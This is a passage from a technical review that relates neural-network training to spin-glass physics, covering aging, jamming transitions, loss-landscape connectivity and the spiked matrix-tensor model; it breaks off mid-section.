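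A loss can stall above zero without the network being trapped. If three points do not lie on a line, the best-fitting line has a positive squared error, even though that error has only one minimum. For the conjecture to hold, small networks must miss lower losses that they could in principle reach. The 2018 experiment cannot settle this, and the team left open whether good minima exist that would take a huge amount of time to find. One could test the conjecture by training a small network on images labeled by a second network of the same size. A perfect fit would then exist, so a stall above zero would mean that training had failed to find it.

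### How fast do small networks age?

In the 3-spin model, the time needed to move a given distance beyond the plateau is proportional to the system's age. Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether the same is true of small networks. They chose a fixed value of the MSD, found the time $t^*$ at which each curve reached it, and compared these times across waiting times:

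$$t^*\propto t_w^{\,\mu}$$

The 3-spin model corresponds to $\mu = 1$. If $\mu$ is below 1, the system's relaxation time grows more slowly than its age, which physicists call subaging.

For MNIST, Herrera Segura and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 7 to 17 units, which gave roughly 5,700 to 14,100 weights for 60,000 images. They averaged $t^*$ over 100 networks at each of six sizes, with the MSD fixed at $10^{-3}$, and fitted the exponent by least squares. The results were consistent with a single value, $\mu=0.709\pm0.017$. A network ten times as old therefore takes about five times as long to move the same distance, whereas the 3-spin model would take ten times as long. The curves for different ages also drew closer together at long times. The researchers know of no counterpart to this in standard glass models.

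The team had first studied a much smaller problem, in which a network predicts which of four stable shapes a group of three atoms will settle into. It had 1,000 examples, and the networks had one, two or three hidden layers and about 70 weights each. Earlier work had searched these landscapes for minima and found about ten for the network with one hidden layer, 1,000 for two layers and 10,000 for three. Yet all three networks aged in nearly the same way, in averages over 100 runs each. (The line that marks the scaling in these plots is drawn by hand, so the agreement is less precise than the MNIST exponent.)

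The most extreme case was a chain of three hidden layers with one unit each, which has only 15 weights. A day-long search of its landscape found a single pair of minima, but the chain still aged.

This weakens the inference from aging to a rough landscape. The argument is that an aging network keeps running into new obstacles, which would require many minima or barriers. A landscape with two minima has hardly any, so the chain must slow down for another reason, such as drift along a gently sloping valley. A thousandfold difference in the number of minima also did not noticeably change the aging of the larger networks. However, the search for minima was not exhaustive, and the paper gives no exponent for the chain, so its aging may differ in detail.

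Weight decay is one possible cause of that slow drift. With the penalty and learning rate used here, a weight that the data do not constrain shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about 100,000 updates, and the runs on the small problem lasted 150,000. A network could therefore drift slowly towards smaller weights for most of its training. Weight decay cannot fully explain aging in small networks, because the published 2018 curves come from training without it.

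### A different exponent

Hertz and Tyrcha (2024), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, found aging of the 3-spin kind in recurrent networks, where each hidden layer also receives its own previous outputs. The networks learned to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. Hertz and Tyrcha measured aging in networks with two hidden layers of 30, 68 or 90 units, which they considered too small, almost exactly large enough and more than large enough to fit the data, respectively.

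At width 30, the curves for waiting times from 200,000 to 3.2 million updates coincided when plotted against $t/t_w$, so $\mu$ is close to 1. At widths 68 and 90, the curves no longer coincided at the longest waiting times, when the loss was close to its final value. The wider networks therefore showed the same interrupted aging reported in 2018. Each result comes from a single run.

The two studies treated noise differently, which might explain the two exponents. Hertz and Tyrcha divided each small increase in the MSD by the noise strength at that moment, which is more accurate than dividing the whole curve by its initial noise. In their networks the noise mostly grew during training. Herrera Segura and colleagues used the uncorrected MSD. Suppose the corrected MSD is proportional to $t/t_w$ while the noise variance grows as $t_w^{0.3}$, doubling with every tenfold increase in age. The uncorrected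 MSD is then

$$\Delta\propto t_w^{0.3}\,\frac{t}{t_w}$$

and the time to reach a fixed value grows as $t_w^{0.7}$. Simple aging would look like subaging with almost exactly the measured exponent. Nobody has measured the noise in the MNIST networks, so this is only a possibility. On the three-atom problem the size of the gradient seemed steady after an early fall, which makes the explanation less likely there.

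### Examples as particles in contact

The 3-spin model is little use for understanding the transition between small and large networks. A large 3-spin system has far more random couplings than spins, so it has no counterpart to a network with more weights than examples. A better comparison is jamming, in which crowded particles lock into a rigid packing. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) developed this comparison for deep networks.

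In a model of soft particles that repel each other only when they overlap, the energy is half the sum of the squared overlaps, so it is zero if every particle has enough room. The quadratic hinge loss from the thermal experiment has the same form, with shortfalls in place of overlaps. An example's shortfall is the amount by which the network's output misses the required margin. An example with a positive shortfall is unsatisfied, even if the network classifies it correctly.

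| Packing of particles | Network |
|---|---|
| Positions | Weights |
| Pair of particles | Training example |
| Overlap of a pair | Shortfall of an example |
| Pair in contact | Unsatisfied example |
| Density | Examples per weight |

Adding examples to a network of fixed size is like squeezing more particles into a box. Gradient descent can find an arrangement without overlaps up to a certain density, beyond which some overlaps always remain.

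The theory predicts the number of contacts at the transition. Suppose a network with $N$ weights is slightly too small, so that its loss is nearly zero but $n_u$ examples are still unsatisfied. All their shortfalls must be nearly zero, which gives $n_u$ equations for the $N$ weights. If the equations are independent, they generally have a solution only if $n_u\le N$.

If training stops at a minimum, $n_u$ has a lower limit. As with other losses, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first has positive curvature in at most $n_u$ directions and zero curvature in the rest. The second has negative curvature in a fraction $C_0$ of all $N$ directions. At a minimum, the positive curvature must offset all the negative curvature, so $n_u\ge C_0N$.

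In a network with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the first part of the Hessian is flat in at least 900 directions. If the second part curves downwards in 500, the two sets share at least 400 dimensions, since there are only 1,000 in all. Moving in any of these shared directions lowers the loss, so the network cannot be stuck at a minimum with a positive loss. In general, such minima cannot exist if $N$ is greater than $n/C_0$. For tanh units, whose output changes smoothly between −1 and 1, Geiger and colleagues measured a $C_0$ of about 0.43. For ReLUs it is about one half, but ReLUs also put kinks in the landscape, which can hold the weights in place even where the curvature would not. With the kinks included, the theory gives at least about one unsatisfied example for every four weights at the transition, and a threshold of at most four weights per example.

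Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) state three assumptions behind the argument in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*. The output must remain sensitive to nearly all the weights, which a poor choice of starting weights can prevent. The fraction $C_0$ must not shrink to zero as networks grow, which is a conjecture. Identical images must have the same label, because no network could fit two different labels for the same image.

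### What the jamming experiments found

Geiger and colleagues trained ReLU networks with about 8,000 weights on random inputs with random labels. With up to 2.8 examples per weight, training satisfied every example. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples per weight jumped to about 0.75, well above the predicted minimum of 0.25. On MNIST, with each image reduced to ten numbers, the number of unsatisfied examples per weight jumped to about 0.5. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers gave nearly the same results on random data.

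The jump to a value below 1 makes networks resemble packings of ellipses more than spheres. Spheres jam when they have exactly as many contacts as degrees of freedom. Ellipses can jam with fewer, because turning an ellipse can increase its overlap with a neighbour, which helps stabilise the packing. Near the transition, the first part of the network's Hessian had many zero eigenvalues in its spectrum, then a gap, then a continuous band, as the theory of such packings predicts.

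In *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018) disagree with Geiger and colleagues about the type of jamming. In most of their solvable two-layer models, the number of unsatisfied examples equals the number of weights at the transition, as for spheres. These models train only the first layer, and Franz and colleagues acknowledge that Geiger and colleagues' fully trained networks seem to belong to a different class. Both teams find a sharp transition, so the dispute is about which details carry over from one model to another.

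The jamming experiments also include direct evidence that small networks end in minima. Geiger and colleagues trained a tanh network with 2,232 weights on 11,000 random examples for 100 million updates, each using all the examples. At the end, only six of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative, and all six were tiny, so the network had almost reached a true minimum with a positive loss. However, this training had no batch noise, so we can't tell from it whether SGD would have stayed there.

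If the comparison with packings holds, motion near the threshold may also be jerky. In a jammed packing, a small push can set off an avalanche, in which many contacts change at once. In packings prone to avalanches, small gaps and overlaps follow characteristic power laws. Geiger and colleagues found similar power laws in networks, though with different exponents. They inferred that training may proceed by sudden changes in the set of examples the network fits, but they did not observe avalanches. The MSD would be a poor way to look for them because it averages over all the weights.

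Hertz and Tyrcha later found a different sign of a transition. As they made their networks narrower, the time needed to reach a given small loss grew roughly in inverse proportion to the distance from a critical width. Noiseless gradient descent with a hinge loss slowed down in the same way. Spin glasses also slow down near some of their transitions, but so does linear regression with random inputs. In regression, the smallest nonzero curvature of the loss vanishes as the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples, even though the loss has no bad minima. The slowdown is therefore good evidence that a critical width exists, but only weak evidence that networks narrower than it behave like a glass.

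### Is the small network stuck, or just too small?

Geiger and colleagues found that the optimiser, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule all shift the threshold slightly, so it does not depend only on whether a perfect fit exists. They concluded that a network just below the threshold is probably in a local minimum, and that a lower loss may exist elsewhere.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* For each network, they increased the number of training examples, restarting from new random weights each time, until the network could no longer classify all of them correctly. They repeated failed runs three times. They also checked that training had reached a minimum, with a small gradient, a steady loss and no negative eigenvalues in the Hessian. On correctly labelled images, SGD fitted more examples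 than gradient descent on the full dataset. When the number of examples is between these two limits, full-batch descent therefore ends in a minimum where the network misclassifies some examples, although the same network can fit them all. With random labels, SGD no longer fitted more examples than full-batch descent.

The threshold depends much more on the type of data than on the optimiser. For random data, the number of weights needed grows in proportion to the number of examples. For MNIST, Geiger and colleagues needed far fewer weights, and the number grew more slowly than the dataset. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that convolutional networks can fit more correctly labelled images than they have weights, while fully connected ones cannot. With random labels, their networks fitted fewer than one example per weight, compared with 2.8 in the jamming experiments. The studies used different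 inputs, networks and stopping rules, so neither ratio is a general constant.

The choice of loss barely changes where the threshold lies but strongly affects how sharp it looks. With the hinge loss, training stops once every example is satisfied. With the negative log-likelihood, the weights of a large network keep growing, and the apparent threshold depends on when training stops. In Geiger and colleagues' shortest runs with this loss, some errors always remained on large datasets, so no threshold appeared. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, found that the scale of the network's initial output also matters. The threshold was lower at scales where the trained networks classified new images well, which they took to mean that a rule that is easier to learn needs fewer weights.

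The ratio of weights to examples therefore can't show which side of the threshold a network is on. One has to train the network and see whether the loss reaches zero, and even then a longer run or another optimiser might give a different result.

### Are the weights confined?

The 2018 team saw possible trapping in their small network. Kerr Winter and Janssen, who used thermal noise, found no plateau from caging in theirs. (Hertz and Tyrcha describe the thermal study as having found caging, but it reports the opposite.) The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

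| | 2018 control | Thermal experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | One, with 10 units | Six, with 30 units each |
| Weights | About 31,000 | 4,830 |
| Data | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in ten classes | 60,000 MNIST images in two groups, ten numbers per image |
| Loss | Squared error | Quadratic hinge |
| Noise | From batches of 100 images | Thermal, with constant strength |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
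| Before the measurement | SGD from random weights | SGD, then at least 20,000 Langevin steps |

The size of the network relative to the task is probably not the main difference. The 2018 network has about 0.6 weights per image, but each image has ten target outputs, so it has about 0.06 weights per target, close to the thermal network's 0.08.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as confinement. *Comparing Dynamics* suggests trapping because the curves coincide at short times, but this is weak evidence. In the 3-spin model the coincidence comes with a plateau, but on its own it shows only that the fast part of the motion does not depend on age, which is also true of free diffusion under steady noise. The noise in a small network need not fade, because some examples always remain unfitted, so its curves can coincide even if nothing confines the weights. Hertz and Tyrcha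 found this coincidence at all three widths, including the one that can fit the data, and there the MSD grew roughly as $t^{0.7}$ instead of levelling off.

Whether a plateau is visible could also depend on the kind of noise. In the earlier bowl with six curvatures, the flattest directions dominate the MSD under thermal noise, which grows more than sixfold between times 1,000 and 10,000. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, as several studies of SGD assume, all six directions level off at the same height. The MSD then grows by only about a quarter over the same interval and looks nearly flat on a logarithmic plot. The weights could therefore appear confined under SGD but not under thermal noise, even though the bowl has no barriers.

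The thermal experiment might also have ended too early. With the same gradient, 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 move the weights as far as 200 steps at a rate of 0.1. The longest waiting time, 150,000 steps, is equivalent to only 1,500 steps at the higher rate, not counting the SGD training that came first. This conversion is rough because the losses differ, but the experiment could have been too short to show a cage that forms late in training.

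One could separate these explanations by training the 10-unit network with SGD, saving its weights at several ages, and continuing from each copy twice, once with batch noise and once with thermal noise of similar strength. If the curve flattened only under batch noise, that noise would be the likely cause. If it flattened under both and then rose again, with the rise coming later in older copies, the small network would show the same kind of temporary confinement as the 3-spin model.

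## What shape is the bottom of the loss landscape?

The bottom of an overparameterised network's loss landscape seems to be broad and largely connected, whereas the deepest minima of the 3-spin model are isolated points. The weights keep diffusing late in training, but this is only weak evidence for such a connected region. Stronger evidence comes from low-loss paths between separately trained networks and from theorems about very wide networks. Even a connected region can be hard to cross, and its exact shape depends on the loss function.

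### What late diffusion implies

If weights keep moving while the loss stays near zero, there must be other low-loss weights nearby. *Comparing Dynamics* reports that the mean squared displacement (MSD) curves late in training have different shapes for different networks, and suggests that the bottom of the landscape may have a different geometry in each.

Diffusion does not show that the bottom of the loss landscape is connected. The perfect solutions of the two-weight toy network, $w_1w_2=1$, form two separate branches. Weak noise could move the weights along one branch forever without taking them to the other, and the mean-squared displacement (MSD) would be the same whether or not the other branch existed.

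Diffusion late in training also reveals nothing about the landscape at higher loss, which the weights have already left. Kerr Winter and Janssen picture the landscape of a large network as a mixture of disordered regions and flat plateaus at zero loss. The weights could diffuse on such a plateau even if the landscape around it were rough.

It is also hard to tell a thin surface from a solid region by measuring diffusion. While some loss remains, the weights move within the region where the loss is below a small positive value, and this region has some thickness in every direction. In the toy network, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 form a strip around each branch, about 0.014 wide near $w_1=w_2=1$.

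### Three losses, three bottoms

With the hinge loss, the loss is zero if every example satisfies an inequality:

$$y_i f_w(x_i)\ge 1$$

If all the inequalities hold strictly, they remain true after any small enough change to the weights. The solutions can therefore fill a region with as many dimensions as there are weights. In the toy network with input 1 and label 1, this region is the set of points where $w_1w_2\ge 1$. The loss is flat in every direction inside it, but the region still has two separate pieces.

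Squared error is zero only when every output equals its target, which gives $P$ equations for $M$ weights. Each independent equation removes one dimension, so the solutions generally form a surface of dimension $M-P$. The toy network has two weights and one equation, which leaves a curve. But if the target is 0 instead of 1, the solutions of $w_1w_2=0$ are two lines that cross, and the set is not a smooth curve at the crossing.

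Cross-entropy loss (the negative log-likelihood) approaches zero only as the weights grow to infinity. For a single weight $w$, the loss $\ln(1+e^{-w})$ is 0.0067 at $w=5$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$. Once a network classifies every example correctly, the bottom of its loss landscape therefore keeps sloping gently downward, and the weights keep drifting slowly along it.

| Loss | Solutions with zero loss | Toy network | Networks in the 2018 experiment |
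|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | A region of full dimension | $w_1w_2\ge1$ | None known |
| Squared error on the raw output | A surface of dimension $M-P$ | $w_1w_2=1$ | None known |
| Negative log-likelihood | Only at infinity | $w_1w_2\to\infty$ | Fully connected, small convolutional |
| Squared error after a sigmoid | Only at infinity, for targets of 0 and 1 | $w_1w_2\to\infty$ | Wide |

Although the wide network uses squared error, its loss also has an exponential tail, because its sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, the usual targets for classes. For a target of 1 and a large raw output $z$, the squared error is about $e^{-2z}$. ResNet-18 is missing from the table because its loss is not stated. For the other three networks, "diffusion at the bottom" means diffusion on a very gentle slope.

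The loss also affects whether a network counts as overparameterised. The fully connected network has about 90,000 weights and is trained on 60,000 images, with ten outputs for each. Fitting arbitrary targets exactly would mean solving 600,000 equations, which is generally impossible with so few weights. Correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest for each image, which many fewer weights can achieve.

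Weight decay also changes the shape of the bottom. Kerr Winter and Janssen note that it destroys the plateaus of the hinge loss. In the toy network with squared error, a penalty of $0.005\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ leaves only two minima, at $w_1=w_2=\pm0.9975$. The curvature along the old curve is 0.02 there, so each minimum is isolated but lies in a nearly flat valley. The main experiments on low-loss paths used such a penalty, but the 2018 experiment did not.

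### Curvature at the end of training

The dimension count $M-P$ fits the Hessian spectra measured in trained networks, where nearly all eigenvalues are close to zero. At a solution with zero squared error, at most $P$ eigenvalues can be nonzero.

The pattern also appears in the Shakespeare model of Ignashin and colleagues, which had learned to replace each character with the next letter of the alphabet. Most of the Hessian eigenvalues were near zero, but the largest was about 217, so the loss was nearly flat in most directions and rose very steeply in some.

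We do not yet have evidence about the bottom of the loss landscape for the largest models. Granziol and Juarev infer from the large negative eigenvalues of the 120-billion-weight model's Hessian that the model had not memorised the Wikipedia text. They estimated the spectrum from only ten iterations of the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, so the spectrum's fine details are uncertain.

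The Hessian can also be flat simply because the network's predictions are confident. For two classes and the logistic loss, the second derivative with respect to the output is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so confident predictions flatten the landscape even in directions that matter for the classification.

Zero curvature does not guarantee a path of equally good solutions. The function $w_1^2+w_2^4$ has zero curvature along $w_2$ at its minimum, but the minimum is a single point. To show that solutions are connected, one has to examine the loss along a path between them.

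### How much flatness comes from symmetry?

Some directions are flat because of symmetries in the network. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. This gives one flat direction per hidden unit, or 200 in the fully connected network. The softmax adds 101 more, because shifting all ten outputs equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Together these make up about 0.3% of the network's directions.

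Swapping hidden units is a symmetry too, but it creates separate copies of a solution instead of flat directions. A layer of 100 units has about $9\times10^{157}$ orderings, and two such layers have about $10^{316}$.

Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys and the cluster of zero eigenvalues to rescaling and swapping symmetries. The count above suggests that these explain only a small part of the flatness. Arjevani also looks for an explanation beyond these symmetries, in a more symmetric configuration that appears after a change to the architecture, the data or the way of measuring distances between weights.

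Rescaling also makes flatness a poor guide to what a network has learned. In the toy network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but the largest curvature is 4 at the first minimum and 200 at the second.

The difference does, however, affect how the weights move. Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. This limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1), so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights would settle near (1, 1) but move away from (10, 0.1). Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, make the general point that the ordinary Hessian governs SGD, rather than a version corrected for rescaling.

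### Paths between separately trained networks

Two teams independently looked for low-loss paths between networks trained from different random weights. Researchers call the existence of such paths mode connectivity, where a mode is a trained solution.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics that starts with points on the straight line between two trained networks. It moves these points downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that they cannot slide to the ends, and adds points wherever the loss between neighbours is too high. They applied it to ten trained networks of each type. They did not need to find a separate low path for every pair, because joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is no greater than the highest loss on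 those two paths.

The table compares the average loss at the trained networks with the average highest loss on the paths. The last column expresses the rise as a share of an untrained network's loss. (DenseNets are networks in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers.)

| Network | Images | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the path | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 4.1% |
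| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 0.7% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.09% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0428 | 0.2978 | 5.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.0050 | 0.0223 | 0.4% |

The title's "essentially no barriers" describes the DenseNets best. All the minima of the 3-spin model lie within about 1.5% of its lowest energy, so a rise of 5.5% would be large for a spin glass. But the rises are upper limits, because the search may have missed lower paths. The deep networks' training loss fell below the highest point of the path only after more than half of the run. The paths therefore connect the networks at a loss typical of late training, not at the bottom of the landscape.

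Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used a simpler path made of two straight segments joined at a movable corner. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path, computed the gradient there and adjusted the corner. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, the error on new CIFAR-10 images rose to 90%, no better than guessing. Along the path with the adjusted corner, the training loss and the error on new images stayed nearly constant for a wide range of networks.

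These paths are not unique. Two searches for a path between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, which were 50 units apart, found paths whose corners were 29.6 units apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many trained networks (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021).

Rescaling cannot explain the paths, because the networks along them make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues combined the ResNet-164 at one end of a path with another from 40% of the way along it. The pair made no more errors than a pair of independently trained networks, so the second network's predictions differed usefully from the first's.

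A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Draxler and colleagues describe how Freeman and Bruna had earlier used a different method on CIFAR-10 and found a rougher landscape. The later successes suggest that at least part of that roughness came from their search.

### How wide is wide enough?

Draxler and colleagues illustrate the role of spare units with a small network whose two hidden units serve different functions. Swapping these functions gives an equally good solution, but the network must misclassify something along the way. With a third unit, the network can make the swap without misclassifying anything. The spare unit takes over the second unit's function, the second learns the first's, and the first then replaces the spare.

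*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) turned a similar idea into a theorem for deep networks. A sublevel set contains all the weights whose loss is at or below a given value. If every sublevel set is connected, a path joins any two solutions without the loss rising above that of the worse one. Nguyen proved that every sublevel set is connected when the first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are training examples and later layers become steadily narrower. The theorem covers any convex loss but requires units such as leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. For ordinary ReLUs, every hidden layer must meet the first layer's width requirement.

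*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the required width of the first layer from $2N$ to $N+1$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With $N+1$ units, at least one unit's outputs on the training examples are a linear combination of the other units' outputs. Adjusting the outgoing weights can therefore transfer that unit's contribution to the others, and its incoming weights can then change without affecting the loss. Repeating this step makes the first layers of the two networks identical.

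With one unit fewer, the set of perfect fits can be disconnected. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units and must fit two examples with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1). The units' outputs on the examples form a 2 × 2 matrix, which must be invertible for a perfect fit, so its determinant cannot be zero. Swapping the units gives another perfect fit but reverses the determinant's sign. Any continuous path between the two solutions must therefore pass through a determinant of zero, where a perfect fit is impossible.

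These results do not settle the question for the 2018 networks. With 50,000 training images, the theorem would require 100,000 hidden units, and the wide network has 10,000 hidden ReLUs. The fully connected network is much further from the required width. The result about disconnected solutions does not apply to these networks either, because it requires as many independent target vectors as hidden units, so with ten outputs it covers at most ten hidden units.

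Gradient descent can fail even on a connected landscape. Nguyen points out that saddles can slow it down, and that from a bad start it can get stuck indefinitely. The 2019 paper also explains why a landscape with no bad local minima can still trap the weights. Along an exponential tail, the loss can fall forever towards a value above the lowest possible loss, which leaves the weights stuck in a bad valley that contains no minimum.

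### Newer and larger models

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 language models with about 30 million weights on five text collections. Before connecting two models, they matched the models' units and removed other symmetries. Loss on held-out text still rose by 0.18 to 0.45 along straight lines between the matched models, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 along paths with one bend.

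They also joined models trained with AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight, to models trained with Muon, which adapts it for each weight matrix as a whole. Between two models with about 50 million weights and held-out losses of 3.51 and 3.48, the loss never exceeded 3.55 at the points they report. The path crosses a region of similarly good models, but their losses are far above zero, so the region is not a zero-loss floor.

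For a network with two hidden units, the same paper gives a dataset on which AdamW and Muon favour perfect solutions in separate pieces of the landscape. On any path between the pieces, the loss must rise to at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the perfect solutions allowed by a single optimiser's limit on the weights are connected.

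Mode connectivity also extends beyond classifiers and language models. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) nearly connected two diffusion models that generate pictures of flowers, and two small models that match photographs with captions. They moved one network towards the other a few layers at a time, retraining it after each step. The method failed when they moved all the layers at once, or retrained with SGD instead of Adam, an adaptive optimiser. The paths are not quite complete because several layers stopped slightly short of their target weights.

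*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports ten successful searches for low-loss paths between pairs of networks that had learned addition modulo 97. The loss stayed below 0.0015 along the paths, and the paper conjectures that all weights below this level form one connected region. Ten successes make an even split into two regions unlikely, because the chance that none of ten random pairs would span both regions is only about 1 in 1,000. But if 5% of trained networks lay in a separate region, that chance would be about 37%. The searches also cannot detect solutions that training never finds.

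### Connected but hard to cross

A path of low loss may still be one that noisy training rarely follows. Di Carlo and colleagues explain this with a valley that has a flat floor but walls of varying steepness:

$$V(x,y)=\frac{1}{2}\,g(y)\,x^2$$

The floor runs along $y$, and $g(y)$ is the curvature across it. Thermal noise makes $x$ fluctuate with variance $T/g(y)$. Averaged over these fluctuations, the slope along $y$ is the same as that of an effective energy

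$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$$

(The paper's version omits the factor of one half.) The noise therefore pushes the system towards wider parts of the valley, even though the floor is level. Physicists call this an entropic force.

If the curvature around a minimum doubles in one direction, the system is only about 1.4 times less likely to be found there. But if it doubles in 20 directions at once, the factor is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000.

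Di Carlo and colleagues found such a rise on low-loss paths between residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Away from the ends, the whole measured part of the Hessian's spectrum shifted upwards. They then placed networks on a path and ran SGD 15 steps at a time, returning the weights to the nearest point on the path after each round. The networks drifted towards the nearer end, and drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise causes the drift. Near the end of the path, they kept drifting towards it even though the loss was rising.

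This experiment shows that the networks are pushed along the path, but not that they are confined to it. Without the repeated correction, SGD left the path. The search for paths minimised only the loss, so it may have missed flatter routes, a bias that Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge.

The 2018 experiment has been cited as evidence that training stays in a single basin, but it reported diffusion near the bottom of the landscape. The two findings are compatible, because weights can diffuse a long way within one part of a connected low-loss region. The mean squared displacement (MSD) measures how far the weights have moved, not whether they could reach those of another trained network.

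### Why the 3-spin minima are isolated

At a stationary point of the 3-spin model, the slope must be zero in each of the $N-1$ directions along the sphere. This gives as many equations as free coordinates, so the stationary points are generally isolated. If a network's weights outnumber the equations they must satisfy, they can still vary in some directions without violating those equations, and if they only have to satisfy inequalities, they may be able to vary in every direction.

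The curvatures are consistent with this count. At the lowest energy, the whole bulk of the Hessian spectrum lies above zero. Minima near the threshold have almost flat directions, but these do not connect one minimum to another, and the barriers between deep minima grow in proportion to $N$.

A comparable test for networks is whether the rise in loss along the best path shrinks as the networks grow. Draxler and colleagues describe barriers as lower in wider and deeper networks, but their results are mixed. When they widened a network with one convolutional layer from 12 to 96 channels, the rise fell from 0.095 to 0.058 on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed on CIFAR-100, going from 0.286 to 0.276. The widest network still had a training loss of 1.05 on CIFAR-100, so the barriers persisted in networks that were far from fitting their data.

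## Do other mean-field models describe networks better?

An overparameterised network usually has a rule to learn and broad regions of perfect solutions. The 3-spin model has neither, because its couplings are random and its lowest energies belong to isolated minima. Either difference could explain why the glass stalls and the network does not, so the mismatch may be specific to this model rather than a failure of mean-field theory in general. Physicists have studied mean-field models with one or both of the missing features. In several of them the dynamics reach the lowest energy, but nobody has yet shown that these models also reproduce how a network's weights move once the loss is near zero.

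### A signal hidden in a glass

Suppose the energy of a glass also contains a weak pull towards one hidden configuration. This is the idea of the spiked matrix-tensor model, which Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, used to explain how descent can avoid bad minima. The hidden configuration, called the signal, is a random direction in $N$ dimensions. The data are noisy products of its components, two at a time in a matrix and three at a time in a tensor. The noise has variance $\Delta_2$ in the matrix and $\Delta_3$ in the tensor, so $1/\Delta_2$ measures how clearly the matrix shows the signal. The loss of a guess $\sigma$ is

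$$\ell(\sigma)=E_3(\sigma)+E_2(\sigma)-\frac{m^3}{3\Delta_3}-\frac{m^2}{2\Delta_2}$$

Here $E_3$ and $E_2$ are random energies from the noise that contain products of three and two variables, respectively. The overlap $m$ is 1 if the guess matches the signal and 0 if the two are unrelated. Without the last two terms, this would be an ordinary mixed spin glass.

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starts from a random guess. With 10,000 variables, the guess's initial overlap with the signal is about 0.01, so the signal terms lower the loss by only about 0.0001. The flow therefore behaves at first as it would in a glass, and the energy falls towards the threshold, where typical stationary points change from saddles to minima.

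### How one eigenvalue opens a way out

Whether the system stays at the threshold depends on the Hessian. At stationary points with no overlap, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues write it for this model as

$$\mathcal{H}=c\left[W+t\,I-\theta\,ee^{T}\right],\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta_3}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}},\qquad \theta=\frac{1}{c\,\Delta_2}$$

The random matrix $W$ comes from the noise, and its eigenvalues fill a semicircle from −2 to 2. The identity matrix $I$ shifts them all by $t$, which grows as the energy falls and equals 2 at the threshold. The last term lowers the curvature by $\theta$ along a single direction $e$, which points towards the signal.

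A small positive $\theta$ may not create a way down, because noise can hide a weak signal completely. Bonnaire and colleagues analyse this effect by adding the noise gradually. If we ignore the shift $t$ for now, one eigenvalue lies at $-\theta$ and all the others at zero before any noise is added. Once the noise has variance $s$, the others have spread into a semicircle whose lower edge is at $-2\sqrt{s}$, and they have pushed the lone eigenvalue down to $-(\theta+s/\theta)$. The edge reaches the lone eigenvalue when $s=\theta^2$.

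The full noise corresponds to $s=1$. If $\theta=0.8$, the lone eigenvalue merges with the semicircle at $s=0.64$, and for larger $s$ no eigenvalue indicates the signal. If $\theta=1.25$, the eigenvalue is still separate at $s=1$, lying at −2.05, just below the semicircle's edge at −2. Mathematicians call the change at $\theta=1$ the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

At the threshold energy, the shift $t=2$ moves the edge of the semicircle to exactly zero. Any eigenvalue that has separated from it must then be negative:

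$$\lambda=c\left(2-\theta-\frac{1}{\theta}\right)=-\frac{c\,(\theta-1)^2}{\theta}$$

The threshold minima have become saddles with a single downhill direction, which leads towards the signal. For $\Delta_3=1$ this happens when $1/\Delta_2$ exceeds 2. The following four cases all have $\Delta_3=1$:

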